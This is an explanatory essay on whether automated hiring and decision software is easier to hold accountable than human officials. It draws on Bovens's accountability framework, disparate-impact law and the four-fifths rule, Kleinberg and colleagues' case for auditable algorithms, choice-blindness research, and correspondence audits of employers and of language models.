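# Are machine decision-makers easier to hold accountable than the human officials they replace?

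## What does it take to hold a decision-maker accountable?

Algorithmic accountability is the question of how people can examine, challenge and correct decisions that software makes or guides. The question arose over decisions that officials once made alone, such as whether to interview a job applicant, grant a loan, release a defendant before trial or pay a benefit. Employers, banks, courts and welfare agencies now give some or all of that work to programs. Some argue that this makes decisions easier to oversee, because an investigator can inspect a program, run it again and fix it. Others argue that it makes them harder to oversee, because companies keep their programs secret, some programs are too complex for anyone to understand, and a program cannot be blamed.

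Suppose a woman applies for a job as an insurance claims clerk and a human recruiter sends her a two-line rejection. She can ask why, and the recruiter may reply that other candidates had more experience. That may be true, it may be a cover for another reason, or the recruiter may sincerely believe it and be mistaken. Nobody can check by having the recruiter judge the same application afresh with a man's name on it. If she sues, her lawyer can question the recruiter under oath. But she cannot see how the other applicants fared, and without that information it is hard to tell an unfair rejection from a fair one.

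Now suppose that software scored her application and the employer discarded everyone below a cut-off. There may be no recruiter to write to, and the employer may have bought the tool without learning how it works. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that such systems can turn away qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces civil rights law at work. But if somebody has kept the application and the version of the program that scored it, an investigator could submit it again with a different name, or with two more years of experience, and see whether the score changes. This is called a counterfactual query, which means asking what the decision would have been if one feature of the case had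 been different. The applicant cannot run the query herself, so she needs the employer, the vendor or a court to give someone access to the system.

If the job is in New York City, she has a little more information. The city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The law does not apply to a recruiter who reads every application unaided.

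### Accountability and its five tasks

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday use of the word, which is often little more than praise for an institution that behaves well, and it can be checked against a real case. A forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor can be an organisation as well as a person, so an employer can have to explain why it rejected an applicant even if nobody on its staff read the application.

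Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if none are imposed, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences can include bad publicity as well as fines or dismissals. Edith Cresson, a European commissioner who faced allegations of nepotism in a Belgian court and the European Court of Justice, lost her public standing and her career that way. Ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish but still get people redress. Transparency alone is not enough. Open records can help a forum but do not create one, so a company that has only posted its source code online has not yet answered to anyone.

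Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI, where the party that answers is usually the system's developer or operator. Kun describes the process as a sequence of states: a request for an explanation, a response, a debate, a judgement, a sanction and an update to the system. A case can stall at any of them, or return from judgement to a new request for data. Kun observes that work on AI tends to focus on the request and the response, and often leaves out the debate. Kun also says that there is no accountability without a sanction, and makes the update a separate state because the purpose of the process is to protect people from the next bad decision.

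All this starts with conduct that somebody already wants to question. The rejected clerk is further back, since she does not know whether anything went wrong. A passage from the political scientist Olsen, which *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, puts establishing facts and assigning causality inside accountability, alongside judging and sanctioning. Dividing the work more finely makes it possible to compare officials with software task by task:

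1. Detection is finding out that a wrong has occurred, in one case or across many.
2. Attribution is tracing the wrong to its cause, which may be a written rule, a bad piece of data, a person's judgement or a choice somebody made while building the software.
3. Explanation is giving the person affected the actual reason for the single decision.
4. Answerability is making some person or organisation respond to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.
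5. Correction is reversing or compensating for the bad decision, and changing whatever produced it.

Success at one of these guarantees very little about the others. In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, filed a charge with the EEOC over a Facebook tool that let employers aim advertisements for roofing, driving and other jobs at men only. Attribution was simple, because the alleged cause was the option to target by sex. But detection was close to impossible for the people affected. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article by Katyal from about 2019, recounts that plaintiffs were hard to find because a user doesn't know which advertisements she is not seeing.

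People can also detect a disparity without finding its cause. An employer's records may show that women advance less often than men but not whether the fault lies with the advertisement, the screening program or the interviewers. A court might then make the employer pay without anyone learning which stage to repair. A correct explanation can also leave a disparity undetected. If the clerk is truthfully told that she was rejected for lack of experience, she may well accept it and never discover that the employer counted part-time years at half their value, which disadvantaged most of the women who applied. Publishing a finding doesn't force anyone to respond to it, either. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the selection rates of different groups, but Gerchick and colleagues point out that it sets no level those rates have to meet.

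A recruiter can lose a job or a reputation, as Cresson did, but a program has neither, so every consequence has to fall on a person or an organisation behind it. In a large organisation, many people may be candidates for blame, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified as one of the barriers to assigning it.

### The kinds of software

How much an investigator could learn by inspecting the software behind a decision depends heavily on what kind of software it is. A rule-based program applies rules that people wrote and can read, such as "refuse the claim if household income exceeds the limit." Someone with the code and enough patience can find the line that led to a particular claimant's refusal, though the rule itself may be stupid or unlawful.

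A training procedure produces a learned model's decision rule by adjusting the model until its outputs fit past cases, so nobody writes the rule in advance. Some learned models are very simple. A risk score is a number that predicts an outcome, such as default on a loan or a missed court date. Its formula may fit on one sheet of paper, with so many points for age and so many for each earlier missed hearing, and a clerk could work out the score by hand. Other learned models pass hundreds of inputs through thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Kun remarks that even professionals cannot understand the inner workings of much current AI.

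Large language models are learned models trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An employer can give the model unedited CVs and instructions in ordinary English, and get back a ranking with a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph is a post-hoc explanation, an account that the model (or, in other cases, a separate method) produces after the decision. It may not match the process that led to the ranking.

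Few decisions are made entirely by a person or entirely by a program. Very often, software makes a recommendation and a person signs the decision. For example, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, or a recruiter gets a ranked list of candidates. The person who signs may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. They keep some discretion, meaning freedom to decide the case by judgement rather than by fixed rule, though a heavy caseload may reduce it. Job applicants often pass through several connected tools as well as human readers, and some bypass the automated stages through informal channels. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that finds audits of a single tool incomplete for this reason.

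Responsibility is harder to assign when a program and a person share a decision. Suppose a program ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top twenty. The recruiter never looked at the applicant ranked twenty-first, and the program ranked her but didn't limit the number of interviews. Her missing out on an interview can be blamed on either the program or the recruiter. The employer combined the two, so it is the obvious party to hold accountable.

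### Two kinds of discrimination and one ratio

Much of the evidence about wrongful decisions concerns discrimination, and most of the vocabulary comes from US employment law, specifically Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied to hiring software. Disparate treatment is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or religion, and the EEOC equates it with intentional discrimination. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a neutral test or procedure disproportionately excludes a protected group and is not job related and consistent with business necessity. A recruiter who throws out women's applications engages in disparate treatment. A minimum height for a desk job may have a disparate impact without any ill will, because it excludes more women than men. Proving disparate treatment usually requires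 finding out someone's reasons, but a disparate impact case can begin by counting how many people in each group were excluded.

The usual measure is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For those, New York's audits replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

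The 0.8 ratio matters because of the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The women's rate in the example passes because it is exactly four-fifths of the highest rate. If 39 women had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

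The four-fifths rule is not the legal test for discrimination, so selecting one more or one fewer woman cannot settle whether an employer broke the law. The EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. Sample size matters because luck can easily produce a large gap in a small group. Suppose men and women have equal chances, and an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by luck about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, selecting 500 men and 400 women gives the same ratio of 0.8, but luck would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries. With ten of each, selecting 5 men and 3 women gives a ratio of 0.6, but luck would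 produce a gap that large about half the time.

Even after a solid finding of adverse impact, the employer can defend the procedure by showing that it measures something the job requires. The guidelines also tell employers to keep records of how their procedures affect each group. If an employer has kept none and employs unusually few people from some group, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the lack of records. But when the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies do not usually examine its separate parts, so a skewed screening program can escape notice if a later stage evens out the totals.

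The EEOC has been preparing to withdraw these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the federal regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. According to the EEOC's abstract, the change would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. Rescission would not repeal Title VII, and New York's auditors would still have to calculate impact ratios under city law.

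### The IBM slide and the readable program

People who distrust automated decisions often quote a page attributed to a 1979 IBM training course, which begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The page's origin is doubtful. A Twitter user seems to have been the first to share a photograph of it, in February 2017, and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, reproduces a reply from IBM's corporate archives, whose staff searched several times and found nothing, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. IBM's website nevertheless attributes the line to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" at the head of Bonderud's article *AI decision-making*.

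The photographs provide some corroboration. *A computer must not be allowed to make an administrative or executive decision*, a thread on the forum Metabunk, reproduces text that readers had made out through the paper. The text sets out a "computer mandate" under three headings. The computer's authority is whatever its social environment grants it, its responsibility is to perform as the programmer directed, and its accountability is "none whatsoever". With so much surrounding material, an elaborate hoax seems unlikely. The photographs most likely show a genuine handout from an IBM workshop, though its date still depends on the word of the person who posted them.

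The slide's argument is partly right. A computer cannot fear dismissal or disgrace, so it cannot be the actor in Bovens's relationship, but someone else might be. One contributor to the same thread objected that whoever delegated authority to the tool is accountable for it, and Bovens's definition allows for that. The slide's conclusion holds only where delegation lets the employer or agency avoid answering for the decision, which has to be established case by case.

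The opposite intuition is that programs are easier to hold accountable than officials, because their rules exist in a form that others can examine. No one can look inside a recruiter's mind to find the rule that rejected an application. This belief often accompanies a much weaker one, that software has no prejudices. Katyal quotes a traditional version of it: "Math isn't human, and so the use of math can't be immoral". Katyal replies that models inherit their makers' oversights and the discrimination already present in their data. This is a good reply to the claim of neutrality, but it doesn't show that programs can't be inspected, and investigators can catch a biased rule if they can read it. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors rest their case for algorithms on that possibility of inspection. Katyal's more direct objection to it is that many programs are proprietary, and courts have often refused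 to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

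## Why might a program be easier to question than a person?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that software is easier to question than people. It argues that discrimination will be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be". The argument does not require anybody to read the software. The paper concedes that algorithms are in one sense undecipherable, because the only way to find out what an algorithm will do is to run it. It describes working this out from the code as a mathematical impossibility, not only something beyond human ability.

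That claim is too sweeping, because the mathematics only rules out a method that would work for every possible program. Many particular programs are easy to read, including a risk score that fits on one sheet of paper. This doesn't weaken the argument, which rests on two other activities. An investigator can examine the data that developers used to build the program, and can experiment with the program by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. Kleinberg and colleagues say that neither is possible with a human being. This is nearly right, though researchers can send a recruiter fictitious applications.

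In a hypothetical lawsuit, a rejected applicant sues a real estate company that has hired few women. She had more schooling than the men it hired, but the company says it gives more weight to work experience, which the men had more of. Her lawyers suspect that the company came up with this reason afterwards. The managers admit nothing when questioned. Some employees overheard misogynistic conversations, but that doesn't settle the matter. The company had no formal hiring rule, only a general sense of who would be the "best worker", so the lawyers have nothing to check its stated reason against.

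Now suppose the company had used a hiring algorithm. The lawyers ask for the program and its data, and their experts find that it treats similar men and women alike, but that its developers built it to predict sales in an employee's first year, a target that lowers women's chances. If the target is sales over two years instead, the disadvantage disappears and the company's total sales barely change. The company would then struggle to defend its choice as a business necessity. The example is set up in the plaintiff's favor, but she could not have got this kind of evidence from the managers.

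None of this works unless the company has kept the program and the data and has to hand them over. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore call for a legal duty to store every component, including the training data, and to open it to examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020) repeats the condition and says that algorithms as applied today can increase the risk of discrimination. For example, if the real estate company lets software choose and then deletes the training data, the plaintiff's lawyers lose the managers' testimony and have no training data to examine in its place.

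### The trainer and the screener

People who talk about "the algorithm" usually mean two programs at once. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a score. The trainer produces the screener by searching past cases for the rule that best predicts some outcome.

To help an employer hire an insurance claims clerk, a developer assembles a spreadsheet with one row for each past employee and columns for what was on their application and how they did in the job. She picks one column as the outcome to predict and decides which other columns the trainer may use as inputs. The trainer calculates which inputs predict the outcome and how much weight each should get. Finally, she tests the resulting screener on past employees she kept out of the training data, because a rule can fit the training cases by luck and fail on new ones.

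Kleinberg and colleagues worry least about the weighting, the step that worries many people most because no human does it. If left-handed employees have done as well as right-handed ones, a standard trainer will give handedness no weight, whatever the developer thinks of left-handed people. Bias is much more likely to come from what the developer chose beforehand. A police department that trains its screener to predict arrests will rank highly the applicants who are likely to make many arrests, and one that trains it to predict rapport with the community will get different officers. Once the developer has chosen the data, the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure, the screener follows mechanically.

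A hiring manager can say that he was looking for good workers without explaining what he meant by "good", but a training algorithm can't run until somebody has specified an outcome for it to predict. An investigator can ask why the developer chose that outcome, those inputs and those past employees' records as training data, and can test the alternatives.

A dishonest developer could still hide an instruction that lowers every woman's score. Kleinberg and colleagues propose that an outside party train its own screener on the same data, because a tampered screener should predict noticeably worse than one built without tampering. Investigators could also feed the trainer invented data in which Black applicants are the more productive group, and check whether the resulting screener still ranks white applicants higher. These checks would catch crude tampering, but they are weaker against a developer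 who builds several equally accurate screeners and keeps the one on which women do worst. An auditor therefore has to compare the gaps between groups as well as the accuracy.

Corrupted data are harder to catch than corrupted code. An employer could deliberately hire only the least productive minority applicants for a few years and then train a screening program on their record. An outside party that reran the training would get the same biased program. To find the problem, the outside party would have to compare the people in the training data with everyone who had applied, which is possible only if the employer kept the rejected applications.

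### Splitting a gap into its sources

Suppose the claims clerk screener gives men an average score of 62 and women 53. The nine-point gap might reflect a real difference between the groups, or something the developer did, or both. In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues show how to divide such a gap into four parts. Write D(v) for the average of any quantity v among men minus its average among women. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the outcome that the developer chose to stand for it, h the best possible prediction of g from the inputs she made available, and t the score that the trained screener actually gives. Then:

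D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

The terms on the right cancel until only D(t) remains, so the equation holds for any numbers at all. It is useful because each part has a meaning. D(f) is the real difference between the groups, and the three brackets are what the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure each add to it. With invented figures for the claims clerks, it might look like this:

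| Quantity | Men | Women | Gap | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 60 | 58 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen outcome, hours worked (g) | 60 | 54 | 6 | 4 |
| Best prediction from available inputs (h) | 61 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| Screener's actual score (t) | 62 | 53 | 9 | 1 |

The developer used hours worked as her measure of a good clerk, and women with children worked shorter hours, which added four points to the gap. She left out a test of accuracy on which women did well, which added two. Her data contained few women, so the trainer estimated their prospects badly, which added one. An employer who attributed the whole gap to differences in ability would be wrong about seven of the nine points. The appendix calls the remaining two structural disadvantage, which may come from discrimination elsewhere, such as in schools. Finding the source of a gap doesn't remove it, but Mullainathan, a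 coauthor of the paper, has argued separately that algorithms are also easier to fix than people.

In practice nobody has the data in the first row of the table, because if the employer could observe true productivity, the developer would have trained the screener on it. Anyone with the screener and the applications can calculate the nine-point gap exactly, but the two sides in a lawsuit would fight over how much of it reflects a real difference in productivity. It is easier to compare two outcomes that are both on file, as the plaintiff's experts did with one-year and two-year sales, because the two sides don't have to agree on what makes a good employee.

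The second row also has gaps, because the employer knows the hours only of people it hired. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible only for people who were hired, released or lent to. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only those who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, the women he hired will do worse than women applicants in general would have, and a screener trained on his data will underrate the next woman to apply. Even a perfect archive would not solve this, because it could not show how the better candidates he turned away would have performed.

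Experiments on the screener also need care. A screener with no input for sex could still penalise career breaks, which more women have. Changing an applicant's sex wouldn't reveal this, because the score would stay the same. Comparing average scores for men and women would be a better test, but it requires a record of each applicant's sex.

Checking the list of inputs can also mislead in the opposite direction. Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 4,274 white and 469 Black college students in the US to simulate admissions, holding the share of admitted students with poor college grades at 14%. When the algorithm ignored race, 7% of those admitted were Black. When it could use race, 19% were, because school results predict college results differently for the two groups, and a single formula underrated many of the Black students. An auditor who objected to any use of race would have preferred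 the version that admitted fewer Black students. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that US courts would be very uncomfortable with the version that used race.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

The case for software depends partly on how badly people explain themselves. Cross-examination can sometimes expose a recruiter who lies about why she rejected someone, but it is much less useful when she sincerely gives the wrong reason.

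Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected evidence that people often misidentify the reasons for their own choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by at a store compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

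Another experiment in the same article, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to hiring. Participants read a file on a woman applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy for clients and flexibility, then said how much each of the five factors had affected each rating. The experimenters could calculate the true effects by comparing the ratings of participants given different versions.

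For intelligence, participants' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94. For the other ratings they barely matched, with correlations of 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for likeability. A separate group, who had never seen the file, guessed how such factors would affect such ratings. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' reports and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying common-sense theories about what affects a judgement, and that the participants weren't observing their own thinking. Common sense is right that good credentials make someone seem intelligent. If recruiters explain themselves in the same way, a recruiter's honest account of a rejection may be no more informative than a stranger's guess.

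This evidence has limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they admit that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The stockings experiment measures an effect on the group, so it cannot identify which shoppers were affected. A shopper who chose the right-most pair, but would have chosen it in any position, was correct to say that position had made no difference to her. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data with different statistical tests concluded that the participants did have access to some of their mental processes.

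In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a failure they named choice blindness. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face, and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

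The invented reasons also sounded like real ones. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. A lawyer or judge may therefore be unable to detect a made-up reason from how it sounds. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* notes that later experiments have reproduced choice blindness in consumer and moral decisions.

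However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) reports evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people covertly detect swaps they never mention. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* also cites other studies in which people had reasonable access to what drove their decisions. Besides, choosing between two strangers' faces is quick and unimportant, and people have no criteria ready for it. A caseworker who refuses a claim because income exceeds a written limit, and notes down the figure, is far better able to explain the decision, and anyone can check the note against the file.

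The findings apply most clearly to hurried judgements made without fixed criteria, as in much hiring. An eye-tracking study by the jobs site TheLadders, which Kleinberg and colleagues cite, found that recruiters spent an average of six seconds on a CV, 80% of it on six items, including the name.

Investigators can detect discrimination by people without relying on what those people say. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical method that would flag hiring that favours one group over similarly qualified members of another, whether a person or a machine made the decisions and regardless of intent. But a pattern across many cases may not help one person. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that courts imposed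 death sentences at a higher rate when the offender was Black and the victim white. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge and required proof of discrimination in his own case. Such proof usually has to come from the decision-makers, who may not know why they decided as they did.

### Should software meet a higher standard?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and co-authors, argues that automated decisions are held to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because critics overestimate how transparent people are. When a judge justifies a sentence, she mentions considerations such as the gravity of the offence, and nobody asks her to describe what was happening in her brain. Zerilli and co-authors think explanations of software should be given at the same level, and should not have to describe the program's internal workings.

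Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). They identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people, and they apply the argument to automated transport. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, "the car mistook him for a shadow" is the sort of explanation a human driver might give, but it doesn't help the engineers who have to prevent the next crash. They need to know what in the sensors or the training data produced the mistake.

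Zerilli and co-authors are right to compare software with people as they really are. But the evidence of human opacity also counts against their remedy, which is software that gives the same kind of reasons people give. If a recruiter's stated reasons often have little to do with why she made a decision, such software will have the same defect, and applicants could trust neither the recruiter nor the software.

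There is also a practical argument for asking more of software, since an employer can store a screener cheaply and rerun it years later. A screener's mistakes can also do more harm, because a vendor can sell it to hundreds of employers. One mistake may then shut the same woman out of all of them, whereas a recruiter who dislikes her can turn her away from only one.

But a double standard can backfire. An employer who finds New York City's bias audit a nuisance can go back to unaided recruiters, whom Local Law 144 does not cover, even if those recruiters discriminate more. Holding software to a higher standard makes most sense for records and testing, which software can supply and people cannot. A rule that someone must understand every step inside a program is harder to justify, since the plaintiff in the real estate example won her point without that understanding. There is no good reason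 to tolerate a larger unexplained gap between men and women from a recruiter than from a screening program.

### Objections to the comparison

Katyal's point about proprietary software is an obvious objection to this argument, because an investigator who can't get the program can't experiment on it. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that they expect vendors to resist disclosing how their products work, and that government agencies often lack the staff to build their own. They also note that some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, retrain so quickly that nobody may have saved the version that made a particular decision. They propose legislation as the remedy. They think it reasonable to expect that storing training data would be affordable, because after the 2008 financial crisis the Dodd-Frank Act made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps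 market. This precedent shows that such records could be kept at a bearable cost, but the people who need them might still not be allowed to see them.

Another objection is that the records will show what the developer chose to predict, but not why. An employer could consider several respectable outcomes and pick the one it knows will exclude women. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that the employer's history limits which explanations it can credibly give. If it says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality above all, its old performance reviews and promotions will show whether it did. That check would work well against a large employer with years of files, but badly against a new company or one that has always rewarded punctuality for bad reasons.

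The outcome a program is trained to predict may also be a human judgement, such as a manager's rating of past employees. The investigator can then see which ratings the trainer used, but the managers may not know why they gave them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that training on past hiring decisions or on managers' ratings builds the managers' biases into the screener. They also limit their argument to programs that learn to predict a specified outcome from past data, and say that other kinds need separate analysis. Those other kinds include a general-purpose language model that ranks CVs, since no employer trained it to predict anything about its staff.

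Perhaps the most serious problem is that the argument compares software at its best with people at their most careless. The algorithm in the real estate example belongs to what the paper calls a "well-regulated world", while the managers go by a general impression and write nothing down. An employer could require its recruiters to score every candidate against published criteria and keep the forms. An expert could then test whether the recruiters gave men more credit than women for the same years of experience. A plaintiff would be better off facing that employer than one that bought a screening program and kept no copy of the version that rejected her.

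Even the best-kept forms record only what the recruiters wrote, though, and nobody can have a recruiter score the same woman again as if she were a man. An investigator can run that test on software, for whatever part of the decision the software makes. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a person overrides an algorithm, good records will show exactly where it happened. If a recruiter passes over a woman whom the screening software ranked first, an investigator can find the override in the log but will have to ask the recruiter for the reason.

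## Hiring: what do audits of employers and audits of screening software reveal?

Correspondence studies are the closest researchers can get to testing how a person would have decided if one detail had been different. Researchers send employers matched fictitious applications that differ in a signal such as the applicant's name, and count which ones get replies. They have recently begun running the same test on software.

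Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace the audit method to American civic groups that worked with researchers in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large tests in which Black and white volunteers went looking for homes. Even carefully matched live testers may differ in manner as well as race, a problem that written applications avoid. In the best-known study using written applications, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (about 9.7% against 6.5%).

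An average like this shows that some employers discriminate but doesn't show which. Suppose an insurer looking for a claims clerk receives two applications with Black names and two with white names, and calls one of the white applicants. That could be chance, since an employer who picked one of the four at random would call a white applicant half the time. Researchers can't find out by sending fifty more applications for the same vacancy, because the employer would notice. So for years regulators couldn't use correspondence studies to decide which employers to investigate, even though the studies gave legislatures evidence of a problem.

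### Finding the employers behind the average

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), got round this by treating a big company's many vacancies as repeated tests of one employer. They chose 108 of the largest US employers and applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. Each job was due to receive four pairs of applications, spread over several days. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers assigned sex, age, education and work history at random so that these would even out. They sent more than 83,000 applications.

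Employers tried to contact about 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The gap varied widely between companies (standard deviation 1.9 points), and the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average only because firms that favoured men offset firms that favoured women.

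Even with about 1,000 applications per firm, luck can produce a sizeable gap. Among the firms that Kline and colleagues eventually singled out, the standard error of the gap ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 points, about as large as the average gap. So for each firm they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large against Black names if the firm treated both groups alike. If none of the 108 firms discriminated, about five would have a p-value below 0.05 by luck. In fact, 31 did. Most of those 31 must be discriminating, but a regulator would want to know how many are not.

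The false discovery rate answers that. It is the expected share of innocent firms among those that an investigator accuses. If the investigator accuses every firm with a p-value up to some cut-off p, the rate is:

false discovery rate = (π₀ × p) / F(p)

Here π₀ is the share of all firms that don't discriminate, and F(p) is the share of all firms with p-values up to the cut-off. Nobody knows π₀, but we can estimate an upper limit from the high p-values. Firms that don't discriminate should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if there were many of them, many firms would have p-values near 1. Few did, and Kline and colleagues estimated that at most 39% of the firms don't discriminate. At a cut-off of 0.0257, which 23 of the 108 firms met, the calculation is 0.39 × 0.0257 / 0.213, or about 0.047. An investigator who accused all 23 should therefore expect to be wrong about roughly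 one of them. With a very cautious upper limit of 60%, 20 firms still qualify at the 5% level.

The 23 included six of the study's eight companies that sold or serviced cars. One of these contacted applicants with white names at a rate 9.5 percentage points higher than applicants with Black names. Kline and colleagues also calculated that discrimination occurred in at least a fifth of the jobs at the 23 firms, so a few rogue managers could not explain the pattern. The study detected discrimination at the level of the firm without anyone's cooperation. But the article withheld the companies' names, so readers could not ask any of them for an explanation.

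### What a reply from an employer leaves out

The experiment ended when an employer made contact. An employer that calls Black applicants as often as white ones may still reject them more often after the interview. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review by Lincoln Quillian and co-authors of over 100 such studies, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 showed substantial further discrimination after the callback. Researchers have practical and ethical reasons to stop early, since a fictitious applicant who attends an interview takes a slot from a real one. They also cannot test hiring for jobs that people fill through friends.

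The experiment also doesn't show what causes a firm's gap, which Kline and colleagues note could come from official policy or from managers' implicit biases. One clue is that the gap was much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers, perhaps because such firms rely more on rules and less on managers' discretion. Kline and colleagues warn that centralising the first decision might just move the discrimination to a later one.

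Kline and colleagues regard any response to an applicant's perceived race as disparate treatment, but think it unclear whether audit statistics alone would win a court case. The law is also unsettled on whether organisations that send in fictitious applicants can sue over how employers treat those applicants. The EEOC can bring a charge without a victim coming forward, but it averaged only 13 such charges a year between 2016 and 2019. The most realistic use for the results is to help an agency choose which companies to investigate. Investigators could then demand the companies' files.

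The experiment was also, in part, an audit of software, because applicants applied through websites. Outside companies hosted the hiring sites of 83 of the 108 firms, and many of these companies advertise automated screening. If their screening had caused the discrimination, firms that shared a host should have had similar gaps, but they mostly didn't. The standard deviation of the gap was only 0.59 points between hosts, against 1.85 between firms. Hosts can therefore explain about 10% of the variation, which is the square of the ratio between those two figures. (The article prints 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) Kline and colleagues conclude that the platforms are not an important source of the differences between firms.

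That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. A bias common to every platform would add to the average gap without making firms differ. The researchers also made sure every fictitious applicant passed any required personality or skills test, so they would not have noticed a test that real Black applicants fail more often.

### The same design on fourteen language models

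In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) replaced the employers with large language models. They took 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. The researchers gave each of 14 models one advertisement and one applicant at a time, and instructed it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

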